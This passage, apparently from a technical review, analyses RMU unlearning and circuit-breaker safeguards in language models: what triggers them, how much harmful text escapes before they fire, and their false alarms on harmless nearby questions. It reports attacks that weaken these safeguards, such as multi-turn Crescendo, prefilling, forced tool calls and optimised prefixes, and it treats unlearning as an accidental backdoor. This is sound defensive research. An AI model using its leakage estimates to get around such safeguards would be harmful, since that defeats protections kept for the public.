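The author then used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into many features that each tend to respond to one recognisable kind of text. In the original Gemma model, the features that contributed most to this direction were generic, such as features for statistical terms and programming concepts. In the RMU model, they included features labelled "words related to infectious diseases" and "terms related to medical imaging". The author concludes that RMU builds the vector that suppresses a topic from the model's existing features for that topic.

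This is consistent with the argument that neurons which already respond to virology text can serve as detectors. The labels describe families of words, which fits a word-level trigger. If biology and cybersecurity share a direction, the model also adds much the same vector for both subjects, even though different words must trigger it. But the author measured which features contribute to the direction and didn't vary the input text to see what triggers the corruption. The labels are also rough. Medical imaging has little to do with biological weapons, and a trigger that broad would also fire on harmless medical questions.

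### Circuit breakers across subjects and languages

Meaning is a more plausible trigger for representation rerouting (RR) than for RMU. RR computes its loss at layers 10 and 20, where the activations have been processed more than at RMU's layer 7, and it trains on conversations instead of research papers. Zou and colleagues also trained models on single categories of harm, and the results give some indication of what RR responds to. On Llama-3-8B, protection carried over mainly to similar categories, while on Mistral-7B, they describe protection as relatively robust to a change of category.

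If the trigger were words specific to one category, protection against that category would hardly carry over to the others, since the vocabulary of computer crime seldom appears in a threatening letter. If the trigger were an abstract sense of harm, protection would carry over about equally to every category. The Llama-3 results fall between these two cases, and in the Mistral results protection comes closer to carrying over equally. The categories are also broad, so two of them may share many subjects and words.

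A shared style could produce the same transfer. A language model wrote the harmful examples in every category, so they probably resemble one another in phrasing as well as in harmfulness. A model could learn to respond to the typical phrasing of a blunt request and a willing answer. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious prompts, which are separate classifiers trained on a model's activations, relied mainly on how the instructions were phrased and on certain trigger words. On Google's Gemma-3-4B, the probes were between 98.6% and 99.6% accurate on four collections of malicious prompts, but their accuracy fell to between 8.0% and 24.5% when the researchers controlled for surface patterns. RR's training data differ from those of the probes, but the same shortcut would also satisfy its loss.

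Translation is a better test of whether RR depends on particular words. Zou and colleagues translated harmful requests into six languages, then translated the replies back into English before judging them. RR reduced the average attack success rate from 19.3% to 3.5% for Llama-3-8B, and from 34.1% to 7.3% for Mistral-7B, which originally had much weaker refusal training. Among the widely spoken languages, Thai showed the smallest relative improvement, with the success rate on Mistral falling from 31.2% to 12.8%. In Zulu, attacks on the original Mistral model succeeded only 6.6% of the time, so there was little room for improvement.

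Zou and colleagues list no translated text in their training data, so a trigger made of English token sequences can't easily explain these results. Something the languages share must help set off the corruption. This property isn't unique to circuit breakers, since the version of Mistral adversarially trained against GCG did slightly better, averaging 4.7%.

Exact wording still affects RR. In one test on Mistral, disguising a key word in a harmful reply delayed the corruption until the model had begun to generate text. The undisguised word was enough to trigger the corruption but was not necessary, because the harmful text that followed also triggered it.

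### The same reply in a longer conversation

Both pure hypotheses predict that a given piece of harmful text will always have the same effect. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this on Llama-3-8B with and without RR. They used Crescendo, an attack that starts with innocent questions and moves toward its goal over several turns. In automated tests on ten harmful objectives, Crescendo succeeded 64.2% of the time against the original model and 54.2% against the model with RR. The success rate against RR was far above the 3.8% average in Zou and colleagues' single-turn tests, although the two studies used different requests and judges.

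To find out why, Bullwinkel and colleagues examined five conversations in which Crescendo had succeeded against the circuit-broken model. They checked these by hand because the automated judge sometimes disagreed with their criteria. They processed the final harmful reply from each conversation again with different amounts of the preceding conversation, from the last exchange alone to all of it. The reply's wording stayed the same, so any change in its activations had to come from the text before it.

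They measured the change with a probe, a small neural network trained on activations from RR's own harmful and harmless examples. The probe labelled each token of the reply as harmful or harmless based on its activation. The share labelled harmful tended to fall as the conversation grew longer, and in most cases it dropped sharply as soon as the input included a second exchange. One of the five, about modifying a firearm, was an exception, perhaps because the harmful examples in RR's training data don't cover that topic.

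RR's trigger seems to depend on the context in which the harmful text appears, because a trigger that depended only on the reply's words or meaning would respond the same way at every conversation length. Bullwinkel and colleagues got nearly identical results when they put the whole earlier conversation into a single user message, so the division into turns made little difference. When they stopped the reply from drawing on the model's own earlier answers, the share of tokens labelled harmful rose in some conversations and barely changed in others. When they replaced the conversation with a direct request for the harmful content, the share rose consistently and significantly.

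The last result suggests that RR responds partly to an openly harmful request. This would follow from its training data, in which most harmful replies come after a short request that states the aim. The original Llama-3 shows the same trend as the conversation grows, so the trend probably comes from how the model represented such text before circuit breakers were added.

Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the probe may have picked up some other difference between its training examples and long conversations. It scored 99.9% on held-out data from the circuit-broken model, but the data appears to have been split by token, so tokens from a single reply could be in both the training and held-out data and raise the score. The circuit breaker had also failed in all five conversations, so it is not very surprising that their activations looked harmless. The informative result is that the activations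 looked more harmful when the researchers removed the earlier turns.

Nobody ran this experiment on RMU, but the step function implies a different result. If one specialist word can set off the corruption, and it then continues, a harmless start to the conversation shouldn't stop a later hazardous word from triggering it. A user who mentioned a virus early on and then changed the subject might also keep getting corrupted answers.

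### Topic and intent

Semantic triggers can depend on a text's topic or on its writer's intent, meaning what the writer wants to do. A nurse, a novelist and a poisoner may ask about the same toxin in the same words. A model that responds to topic treats all three alike, while one that responds to intent needs evidence about the person, which the rest of the conversation may or may not contain.

RMU doesn't teach a model to recognize intent, because people with legitimate purposes wrote most of the text in both the forget set and the retain set. Consistent with this, Łucki and colleagues found in their conversations with the model that it couldn't distinguish malicious from benevolent intentions.

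RR's training data contain more information about intent, but some examples train the model to respond to content instead. The harmful set includes requests that state a harmful aim, and the retain set includes XSTest, whose harmless prompts use alarming words in innocent senses. Training therefore penalizes a model that responds to those words alone. For Llama-3, however, some of the harmful examples contain only the reply, without showing who asked for it or why. These examples make the circuit breaker more likely to fire after a jailbreak and less likely to depend on the user's intent.

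A model may also represent intent internally without using it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) studied ordinary refusals in OLMo-3, an open language model, and found that they follow the apparent harmfulness of a request and depend only weakly on the intent behind it. The model refused only about 17% of requests that were harmful because of the user's intent, even at the highest severity. Editing the activations moved the model's judgement of a request by 0.66 on the paper's scale, but moved its refusals by at most about 0.25.

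Refusal is a different mechanism from corruption, so these figures don't apply to circuit breakers. But they show that a safeguard can fail to use information the model already has.

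## How much harmful text comes out before the corruption starts

A language model computes each token's activations from that token and the ones before it, so the corruption can't respond to words the model hasn't processed yet. If a user's request contains the trigger, the corruption can start before the model writes anything. If only the answer contains it, the model has to write part of the answer first, and the user can read that part. Many jailbreaks work by making a harmful request look mild, so the corruption is likely to start latest in the conversations where the defence matters most.

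Both methods train the model to start corrupting its activations early, because their losses cover every token of a hazardous text, including the first. But some of the examples that Zou and colleagues used for Llama-3 contain only the harmful answer, without a request, and answers often open with words that could introduce anything, such as a promise to list some steps. Harmless answers in the retain set probably open the same way, so nothing in the answer separates the two cases until the wording diverges. The model could treat the missing request as a cue, since retain-set conversations include a request, but that cue wouldn't help in a real conversation. The model can therefore learn from these examples to corrupt its activations a few tokens into an answer, once the text is recognisably harmful. When a jailbreak has disguised the request, the defence depends on this later onset.

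### A reply that decays

In 2024, Łucki and colleagues asked the RMU version of Zephyr-7B how to protect oneself from bacteria. The reply began with sound advice about washing hands with soap for at least 20 seconds, and its first 27 words contained no mistakes. The next sentence was understandable but had a grammatical error and recommended a "hand sananitizer". The second item in the reply's list drifted into a remark about parts of a journey that may walk away, and the rest was mostly repeated fragments.

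The corruption started much earlier on plainly hazardous questions. On Arditi and Chughtai's prompts, the activations had already changed at the last token of the prompt, and the answers were useless from the first word.

Łucki and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop explains the slow decay. A mildly dangerous concept in the question leads the model to write more dangerous concepts in its answer. Each one adds noise to the residual stream, which makes the following words worse. The idealised gate formula shows how this could work. In the earlier example, a fully open gate added a vector of length 50 to an activation of length 5, which shrank the original content to about a tenth of its size. With the gate at 0.04, the added vector has length 2 and the content keeps 93% of its size. It keeps 71% at 0.1 and 45% at 0.2. If "bacteria" opened the gate slightly and later words opened it further,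 the reply would start out fluent and get steadily worse.

The loop explains the beginning of the decay better than the end, where the reply contains hardly any words related to disease. Noise from earlier words may have persisted. The model also had to continue from its own garbled text, which would produce further errors even without a trigger. But garbled text can't be the only cause, because the RMU model's output still degenerated when Łucki and colleagues gave it part of a correct answer to continue, at several lengths. All of this evidence comes from informal conversations, and Łucki and colleagues offer the loop as a hypothesis.

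For a more systematic test on hazardous questions, they had the original Zephyr-7B write 50-token continuations of the WMDP biology questions, then measured the RMU model's perplexity on that text. It was about 2,370, which means that the RMU model gave each next token a typical probability of 1 in 2,370. The original model's perplexity was about 1.5, or a typical probability of about two in three. The RMU model was given the correct preceding words for each prediction, so it couldn't have continued the answer even from a correct start. An average over 50 tokens could hide one or two readable words at the beginning, but RMU leaks very little on these questions.

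### When circuit breakers fire

For RR, the timing evidence comes from plots by Zou and colleagues, who supplied the opening of a harmful reply and compared activations token by token, with and without circuit breakers. When the opening introduced instructions for making a drug, the cosines and norms changed sharply within the supplied text, before Llama-3 had generated any tokens. The same happened in Mistral-7B, and in both models when the opening concerned a bomb. In the bomb example, the norms rose clearly at layer 20 but hardly grew at layer 10.

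In the Mistral example with a disguised key word, the cosines fell only slightly, and the norms in the later layers jumped after generation had begun. Zou and colleagues call this a common scenario, in which a model under attack starts on harmful content but switches to meaningless output "before harmful knowledge is revealed". Five plots are not much evidence for that claim. Activations show when the corruption started, but checking whether the model had already revealed something useful requires reading the text it generated.

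The attack results are broader but less direct evidence. In their prefilling attack, Zou and colleagues began the model's reply with a sentence that agreed to the request and restated it. Circuit breakers reduced the attack's success rate from 84.9% to 3.3% on Llama-3 and from 95.0% to 4.9% on Mistral. They used this kind of generic opening for every request, and they note that including part of the requested content can make the attack stronger. It might also make a circuit breaker start corrupting activations sooner, because there is more harmful text to trigger it.

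### How many tokens get out

The earlier assumption that the trigger fires independently at each harmful token, here with probability p, also gives an estimate of how much text escapes. The chance that exactly k harmful tokens come out first is

(1 − p)^k · p

and the average number is (1 − p)/p.

| Chance of firing at each token | Average harmful tokens before onset | Replies that reach 50 harmful tokens |
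|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 61% |
| 2% | 49 | 36% |
| 5% | 19 | 8% |
| 10% | 9 | 0.5% |

At 5%, the 19 tokens are about 14 English words, enough to name a chemical or give one instruction but too few for a procedure. About half the replies would break down by the fourteenth harmful token, but some would run much longer. A user who made twenty attempts would have about an 80% chance of getting at least one reply with 50 harmful tokens before it broke down. These counts exclude harmless text, such as a general introduction, which the model could write with little risk of setting off the trigger.

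Independence is again the weakest assumption. Suppose an attack evades the trigger in half of all replies, and in the other half the trigger fires with probability 10% at each token. The average chance at the first token is still 5%, but about 50% of replies now reach 50 harmful tokens, compared with 8% before. The multi-turn experiments of Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that real replies differ in this way, since the activations for the same harmful text looked less harmful when a long conversation preceded it.

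A feedback loop would have the opposite effect. If the chance of firing were 1% at the first harmful token, 2% at the second, 3% at the third and so on, half the replies would get through 11 harmful tokens, close to the result for a constant 5%. But only about 1 in 200 would get through 30, compared with about 1 in 5 at a constant 5%. The average leak would fall from 19 tokens to about 11 because long leaks would almost disappear. The point at which half the replies have broken down is therefore a poor guide to the risk from harms that require a long answer.

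### What the usual scores miss

When WMDP is scored by the most probable option letter, the model generates no text, so the score can't measure how much harmful text would come out before the corruption starts. WMDP questions also tend to contain hazardous vocabulary, which starts the corruption before the model reaches the answer. A low score is good evidence of how the model handles questions with such vocabulary, but weak evidence of how it handles mild questions with hazardous answers.

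In HarmBench, the model writes a reply and a judge gives a single verdict on all of it. If a reply gave three steps of a twelve-step procedure before turning to gibberish, the judge would probably mark it as a failed attack. An attack success rate of 3.3% therefore doesn't measure how much harmful text the other 96.7% of replies contained.

Some optimised prefixes made the RMU model fluent but left its answers wrong. Łucki and colleagues warn that keyword matching or an automated judge may count such replies as successful jailbreaks.

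Finer measures exist for the reasoning that some models write before they answer. *CiPO* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method for such models, has a judge rate from 0 to 1 how far the reasoning retains, reconstructs or hints at the forgotten fact. *HarmThoughts* (2026) is a benchmark for classifying each sentence of a model's reasoning by its role in moving toward or away from harmful compliance. The reasoning comes from four open models that often comply with harmful requests even without a jailbreak. Labels like these could show how many harmful sentences a model with circuit breakers writes before the gibberish starts. For chemistry or biology, a judge would also have to check whether those sentences are correct.

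Testing a single reply to each question can also understate the leakage. *Leak@k* (2025) sampled several answers to each WMDP question from unlearned models and measured how leakage changed with the number of answers, k. Zephyr-7B with RMU leaked little at low sampling randomness, but at high randomness its leakage rose clearly as k grew. With NPO, leakage stayed flat at 26%.

Part of that rise may be luck. If one right letter among k answers counts as a leak, guessing on a four-option question would succeed 94% of the time with ten answers, because 1 − 0.75^10 is 0.94. *Leak@k* also has a judge compare free-form answers with the right option, and random guesses are less likely to pass that test. Repeated sampling could also help an attacker because the corruption would start at different points in different samples, and the attacker could keep the longest readable reply.

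### A single tool call

An agent can do harm with very few tokens. When Zou and colleagues forced Llama-3 to begin with a function call, circuit breakers cut the harmful requests it carried out from 82 to 14. Forcing the call resembles prefilling, since the response already starts by complying. Zou and colleagues judged the results with GPT-4-turbo because HarmBench's own classifier wasn't trained on function calls.

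This result is better than a simple token calculation would suggest. Suppose a call takes 20 tokens, all of them count as harmful, and the trigger fires 5% of the time at each. About 36% of calls would then finish before the corruption starts, but the actual success rate was 14 out of 82, or 17%. Most likely, the corruption often started before the call, because the test requests state their harmful aim openly and the RR loss also covers the user's text. Zou and colleagues had also added function-calling examples to both training sets. For the harmful set, one language model wrote requests to fit existing functions, and GPT-3.5-turbo then carried them out. A circuit breaker trained only on chat might do worse, and so might this one if the request looked innocent and only the call was harmful.

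The effect of corruption that starts late also depends on where in the function call it begins. In the test request for a false lottery email, the function name and address are harmless alone, and the deception is in the body. If the corruption turns the body into nonsense but leaves the call's format intact, the software may still send a useless email. If it damages the format, the software may be unable to run the call. In a call that deletes a file or sends a payment, the harm comes entirely from the function name and one or two arguments, so corruption that starts after them is too late to prevent it.

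### Reasoning models

Most of the experiments from 2024 used models that answer straight away. Reasoning models first write a long chain of thought, called a reasoning trace, and then give a final answer. Harmful text can also leak in the trace, and tests that look only at the answer miss it. In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) applied RMU to two reasoning models, versions of Llama and Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They then had OpenAI's o3-mini sort the traces on WMDP questions into four categories: those that were irrelevant, added knowledge relevant to the question, correctly ruled out a wrong option, or pointed to the right one. They counted the last three as leaks. The table also includes their modified method, R²MU. All figures are percentages.

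| Model and measure | Original | RMU | R²MU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters: final answers correct | 61.8 | 30.7 | 30.9 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters: traces that leak | 72.5 | 19.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters: final answers correct | 75.7 | 30.6 | 30.7 |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters: traces that leak | 86.5 | 31.2 | 0.0 |

RMU looks as effective as it did on Zephyr-7B if only the final answers are judged. The reasoning traces leak more, and on the larger model nearly a third of them do. If RMU acted as a strict step function, fewer traces would leak, because the hazardous words are already in the question and should corrupt everything after them.

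The leaks are probably milder than they look from the percentages. If every leaking trace from the 8-billion-parameter model had led to the right answer and the model had guessed on the rest, accuracy would have been about 40%, well above the measured 30.7%. The second category is also broad enough to include ordinary background facts. Still, a user who can see the trace might combine such a fact with something they already know.

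Wang and colleagues forced the models to begin with an empty reasoning segment, which reduced leakage only from 19.7% to 18.9% on the smaller model. They explain that this gives little control in biology, where answers often need little reasoning. Penalising words that signal reconsideration, such as "wait", worked no better. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) reports that suppressing the reasoning can restore unlearned answers. In one of its training runs, answer accuracy rose to the ceiling when the model skipped its reasoning.

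R²MU instead adds reasoning to the forget set. Wang and colleagues cut each hazardous document into segments, had the model write a trace about each segment, and trained the activations on those traces toward RMU's target vector:

trace loss = average over traces of ‖h(r) − c·u‖²

where h(r) stands for the activations on trace r. With this loss alone, the smaller model scored 0% on all three of their tests of mathematical and scientific reasoning. The corruption had apparently become attached to reasoning in general. Adding worked mathematics to the retain set brought the score on MATH-500, one of the three, back to 84.2%, close to the original 86.0%. Wang and colleagues didn't test R²MU against attacks or further fine-tuning, so the low leakage doesn't show that the knowledge has gone.

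Other work also treats the trace as part of what unlearning must cover. *REDaCT* (2026) defines the goal for reasoning models as removing the influence of the forget set from both traces and final answers. *ShadowBench* (2026) shows that a trace can carry information the model later uses. The researchers trained a model to forget Elon Musk. After one pass through the data, the usual measure of overlap with the forgotten text had collapsed, but his name still appeared in almost all the traces. They then took 50 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly with reasoning and told it not to mention the person's name while thinking. Accuracy fell to 63%. Some of that fall may have had nothing to do with the name, because the model had already got every question right and any disturbance could only lower the score.

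Circuit breakers have worked less well on reasoning models. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (*SAFEPATH*, 2025) trained them into the same 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, using 3,724 harmful examples, each with a question, a reasoning trace and an answer. They report that the method "struggles to provide robust protection", while two other methods developed for non-reasoning models did suppress some of the jailbreaks. Jeung and colleagues were promoting a competing defence and tested only one model, so better settings might have helped. But the training data included harmful reasoning, so a lack of such examples can't explain the weak result.

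Their own defence gives some evidence that timing matters. It trains the model to begin its reasoning about harmful requests with a short sentence about thinking of safety first. They also tested a version without training, in which they inserted such a sentence at either the start or the end of the reasoning. For a 7-billion-parameter model, harmfulness on a standard set of harmful requests was 30.4 points lower with the sentence at the start than at the end. For an 8-billion-parameter model, it was 18.1 points lower. But scrambling activations is a much stronger intervention than inserting a sentence, and might still stop a model late in its reasoning.

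The hardest case is a request whose harm appears only after many steps of reasoning. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) studies a detector that uses only the activations computed on the prompt. The detector scored at most 1.7 points lower on a reasoning version of Qwen3-8B than on the ordinary version, which suggests that harmful intent is usually detectable from the start. According to the paper, however, the detector would miss a prompt that leads to a harmful conclusion only after extended reasoning. A circuit breaker can still take effect at that point, because it also acts on text the model generates.

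Whether the corruption happens early enough depends on who can see the trace. With an open model, the user can read everything written before the corruption starts. A company that hides the trace could benefit from the delay, because the first harmful tokens would appear in the hidden trace and might trigger the corruption before the final answer begins. This would work only if the corruption persisted from the trace into the answer, as it persisted across the rest of the prompt in Zephyr-7B.

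## False alarms on harmless questions about nearby topics

Nurses, students and security staff ask about viruses and malware for ordinary reasons. A model trained with RMU or representation rerouting (RR) may also corrupt its answers to these harmless questions, as the RMU version of Zephyr-7B did when someone asked how to avoid bacteria. This problem barely affects scores on general benchmarks because most of their questions are far from the hazardous subjects.

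### Why a topic trigger errs near its boundary

The RMU loss itself implies that some harmless text will set off the corruption. Suppose the layers that RMU edits can sort text into kinds but can't distinguish between two texts of the same kind. Let f be the share of forget-set tokens that belong to one kind, and r the share of retain-set tokens. The part of the loss due to this kind of text is

f · ‖h − c·u‖² + α · r · ‖h − h₀‖²

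If training could set h freely for each kind, the minimum would be at

h = h₀ + g · (c·u − h₀), with g = f / (f + α·r)

The gate g therefore depends on how common the text is in the two training sets, not on how dangerous it is. If a kind of text appears even rarely in the forget set and never in the retain set, g is 1. Real training moves toward this minimum but doesn't reach it, because it stops after a few hundred steps and can change only a few weights.

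Suppose the edited layers can't tell hazardous virology from ordinary virology, and virology of both sorts makes up half of the forget set. With α at 1,200, the gate depends on the retain set as follows:

| Virology in the retain set | Gate on all virology text |
|---|---|
| none | 1.00 |
| 1 token in 10,000 | 0.81 |
| 1 token in 1,000 | 0.29 |
| 1 token in 100 | 0.04 |

Adding harmless virology to the retain set prevents false alarms on students' questions, but it also stops RMU from corrupting activations on the hazardous papers. A developer can avoid this trade-off only if the edited layers represent the two kinds of virology differently. The trade-off may also explain why RMU worked better with Wikipedia articles than with retain sets closer to the hazardous material, a result that Li and colleagues attributed to relearning.

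Scores on neighbouring subjects fit this picture. In Li and colleagues' results, which Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) reproduce in *Position*, RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score by only one point. But its virology score fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of guessing, and its computer security score fell from 65.0% to 45.0%. Its scores fell by only five points in college biology and one point in college computer science.

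Some of this may not be error. Thaker and colleagues point out that successful unlearning should lower scores on retain-test questions that depend on the material to be forgotten. WMDP doesn't define where hazardous virology ends, so nobody can say how far the virology score should fall.

The separation is harder still when the forgotten and retained material belong to the same genre. Dang and colleagues applied RMU to a Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned on BBC news, with one group of articles as the forget set and Wikipedia text again as the retain set. They then asked the model about the forgotten articles and about other articles, scoring each answer by its overlap with the correct one. Before unlearning, the model scored 64.2 on both sets of questions.

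| Length of RMU's target vector | Forgotten articles | Other articles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65.5 | 55.0 |
| 130 | 56.2 | 49.0 |
| 140 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| 150 | 13.7 | 18.0 |

With the shortest target, the model lost nine points on the articles it should have kept and none on those it should have forgotten. With the longest, it lost most of its knowledge of both. Dang and colleagues describe these runs as poorly calibrated and consider the benchmark a bad fit for their purposes. But no target length they tried made the model forget selectively, and the retain set contained no news, so training did little to make the model treat one BBC article differently from another.

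### One word in a wrong answer

Low scores in virology could reflect lost knowledge or a false alarm. Thaker and colleagues designed a test that separates the two by adding a hazardous term to questions without changing the correct answer. They took the multiple-choice questions from MMLU and replaced one randomly chosen wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the forget set. They removed questions containing "EXCEPT" or "NOT", because "SARS-CoV-2" might be a correct answer to those.

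This change should make a question slightly easier, since a virus is rarely a plausible answer to a question about law or anatomy. The original Zephyr-7B generally improved, but the RMU version's accuracy fell by nearly 30% on college biology and 28% over all subjects. These must be percentage points, because Thaker and colleagues describe the resulting accuracy as near-random. They also tested RMU combined with latent adversarial training, which aims to make unlearning harder to undo. That model scored below chance in every category tested, so the added robustness seems to have made over-triggering worse.

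Dang and colleagues later ran much the same test on their own RMU models, and the drop in accuracy varied a good deal between models. Their RMU version of Zephyr-7B fell from 56.8% on the normal questions to 47.3% on the altered ones, a smaller drop than the earlier study found with its version. Zephyr-7B without RMU scored 58.4% and 59.8%. Llama-3-8B with RMU fell from 60.3% to 34.4%, and Mistral-7B with RMU from 58.2% to 27.2%. If the term either reduces the model to guessing or has no effect, it spoiled about 30% of Zephyr's answers, 73% of Llama's and 93% of Mistral's.

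A wrong option can do so much harm because the model reads the question and all the options before it predicts a letter. In the Zephyr-7B example that Łucki and colleagues examined, the corruption began at a piece of one medical word and continued through the ordinary words after it. If "SARS-CoV-2" triggers corruption in the same way, the model's activations would still be corrupted when it chooses its answer.

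These questions are harmless but contain hazardous vocabulary, so a trigger that responds to words should behave differently on them from one that responds to meaning. A trigger based on the topic or purpose of the whole question would ignore one odd option in an anatomy quiz. RMU's trigger often reacts to that option, which is better evidence for a word-level trigger than the informal conversations about infection are.

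Dang and colleagues used a separate model that converts text into vectors to measure how closely two-word phrases from the forget set matched the meaning of the documents they came from. The phrases that matched most closely lowered accuracy most when inserted into MMLU answer options. Longer phrases also lowered accuracy more. Zephyr-7B with RMU scored 52.7% with phrases of length 2, 48.3% with length 4, 44.6% with length 8 and 41.8% with length 16. This suggests that the corruption increases as hazardous vocabulary accumulates. The results also fit the frequency formula, since phrases typical of a virology paper rarely appear in Wikipedia.

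A user might also ask two questions at once. Thaker and colleagues used the TOFU dataset of invented authors to pair a question about an author the model should have forgotten with a question about one it should remember. A model trained by preference optimization to decline questions about the forgotten authors often refused the whole request, so its answers about the remembered authors got much worse. A model trained by gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set, remained stable but had scored lower to begin with. They didn't test RMU on these pairs. Its gate tends to stay open once triggered, so it would probably answer a harmless question better before a hazardous one than after it.

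### Forgetting as planting a backdoor

Dang and colleagues explain these failures by treating unlearning as an accidental backdoor attack. In an ordinary attack, someone adds poisoned examples to a model's training data, each pairing a trigger, such as an odd phrase, with an output the attacker wants. Clean examples teach the model to behave normally otherwise, so nobody notices the backdoor until the trigger appears.

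RMU has the same structure. The forget set takes the place of the poisoned examples, and the retain set that of the clean ones. An attacker needs a function T that inserts the trigger and a function Ω that assigns the target output. In RMU,

T(h) = h and Ω(h₀) = c·u

because the developer leaves the hazardous text as it is and assigns the random vector as its target. The developer has then, without meaning to, taught the model to associate whatever marks the forget set with a ruined activation. Dang and colleagues add that the model gains no new malicious ability, as it might in a real attack. They conclude that unlearning methods of this kind hide knowledge instead of erasing it.

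The comparison explains why a single word, used with no hostile purpose, can be enough to trigger the corruption. It explains less about which words become triggers, because a virology paper also contains "the" and "between". Those words don't become triggers because the retain set penalises corruption on words that are common in Wikipedia. An attacker picks a rare trigger so that ordinary users won't use it by accident, whereas RMU's triggers include terms that doctors use every day.

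Methods that don't edit activations also have this problem, and they did worse in this test. Relative to the original Zephyr-7B, the "SARS-CoV-2" option lowered accuracy by an average of 23.3% for RMU and two of its variants, and by an average of 43.3% for six competing methods derived from preference optimization, including versions of NPO and DPO.

Dang and colleagues also model what a stray term does inside the network. They assume that it shifts the activation of a harmless question by a small random vector ε, with mean 0 and variance η in each coordinate. To a first approximation, the output then shifts by a random amount with covariance

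η · JᵀJ

where J is the derivative of the output with respect to the activation. A larger η means a more erratic answer. They infer that a longer target vector should make an RMU model more fragile, since it increases the disturbance that forget-set terms cause. In their experiments on Zephyr-7B, accuracy on the altered questions did tend to fall as they lengthened the target.

The assumption of a random shift fits poorly with how RMU works. Under the gate formula, every stray term adds a multiple of the same vector u, so the shifts would average to something well away from zero. To check their assumption, Dang and colleagues plotted the shifts along the two directions in which they varied most and found a cloud centred near zero. But the standard form of this analysis subtracts the average first, which would hide any shift common to all the questions. The prediction about target length doesn't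 depend on the shift being random, because a longer vector does more damage either way.

The same result is another reason not to move RMU to later layers, even though the trigger could depend more on meaning there. Unlearning at later layers needs a longer target vector, which makes each false alarm worse, so Dang and colleagues recommend editing early layers.

### Random noise as a remedy

If the forget loss plants a backdoor, the retain loss can serve as the defence against it. Dang and colleagues propose Random Noise Augmentation (RNA), which adds a fresh random vector δ to the frozen model's activation on each retain-set text. The retain loss becomes

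retain loss = average over tokens of ‖h(t) − (h₀(t) + δ)‖²

They argue that this blurs the line between text that triggers the corruption and text that doesn't, so one hazardous word in a harmless question has less effect. The method changes the activations of a single layer and needs no extra passes through the model. The table shows the method's effect on three RMU models. Lower is better for the WMDP score, which is the average of biology and cybersecurity.

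| Model and test | RMU | RMU with added noise |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, WMDP | 28.2 | 29.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, MMLU | 56.8 | 56.9 |
| Zephyr-7B, MMLU with the stray term | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, WMDP | 31.4 | 34.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU | 60.3 | 60.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU with the stray term | 34.4 | 47.3 |
| Mistral-7B, WMDP | 31.7 | 31.7 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 58.2 | 58.6 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU with the stray term | 27.2 | 42.2 |

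The noise recovered part of the lost accuracy on every model, but no model regained its score on the unaltered questions. It also raised accuracy on real questions about neighbouring subjects. Accuracy in college biology rose from 34.7% to 60.4% on Llama-3-8B and from 25.0% to 38.1% on Mistral-7B. In computer security, it rose by four points on Llama-3-8B and thirteen on Mistral-7B.

On Llama-3-8B, both versions started from the same model, and the one trained with noise scored only three points higher on WMDP. The version trained without noise therefore lost about 26 points on college biology that it didn't need to lose to get a low WMDP score, mostly because of false alarms on harmless questions.

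Dang and colleagues support the method with a theorem about the probability that added noise cancels the effect of a stray term:

P ≈ 1/2 − (1/π) · arctan( √(η/ν) / (1 + ρ) )

Here ν is the variance of the added noise, and ρ compares how sensitive the model's loss is to small changes with and without the stray term. If the two kinds of noise are equally strong and ρ is 1, the probability is about 35%. The probability can never exceed 50%, so the guarantee is weak.

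The proof also assumes that the finished model's activations contain random noise, whereas a trained model computes the same activation every time it reads the same text. For RMU's squared loss, the noise doesn't even move the target, because

average over δ of ‖h − h₀ − δ‖² = ‖h − h₀‖² + a constant

The added noise only makes each training step less precise. A likelier explanation of the gains is that imprecise steps stop the model from fitting a very sharp gate. If so, other techniques against overfitting should help a little too, and on Zephyr-7B they did. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, raised accuracy on the altered questions from 47.3% to 49.7%, and dropout, which randomly switches off part of the input, raised it to 49.4%. RNA raised it to 52.3%, but Dang and colleagues tried ten noise levels and reported the best, which may inflate that score somewhat.

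Adding noise did not help RMU models with longer hazardous phrases. For phrases of two to sixteen words, scores were 0.4 to 1.8 points lower with noise than without it. Adaptive RMU, which scales the target to each token's original activation, gained about five points with the shorter phrases. Noise may therefore help ordinary RMU only with the kind of single term used in the main test.

It also has costs:

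- The models relearn faster. When Dang and colleagues fine-tuned them on between 5 and 1,000 samples from the forget set, those trained with noise recovered their WMDP scores sooner. They generally recovered more after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text as well.
- Resistance to other recovery methods changed unpredictably. An optimised prefix raised biology accuracy to 42.8% on the RMU model with noise, against 30.9% without it, while directional ablation recovered less with noise (59.4%) than without (64.0%).
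- The developer has to search for the right noise level. Too much noise lowers accuracy on harmless questions again, and repeating the search for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would be expensive.
- It doesn't repair a badly calibrated unlearning run. On the BBC articles, with the longest target vector, adding noise raised the score on other articles from 18.0 to as much as 51.0, but the score on the forgotten articles rose from 13.7 to 53.9.

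The faster relearning matters most for models with public weights. A company that hosts its model and doesn't allow fine-tuning could reasonably accept it in exchange for fewer corrupted answers to harmless questions.

### Circuit breakers on ordinary and borderline requests

RR's retain set of conversations covers more of what users ask than RMU's encyclopedia articles do. Zou and colleagues tested RR on requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found that refusals rose from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3-8B and from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral-7B. Most of these requests have nothing to do with harm, so the figures reflect an average user's experience. They don't show how the models respond to harmless questions from people whose work or curiosity brings them close to a dangerous subject.

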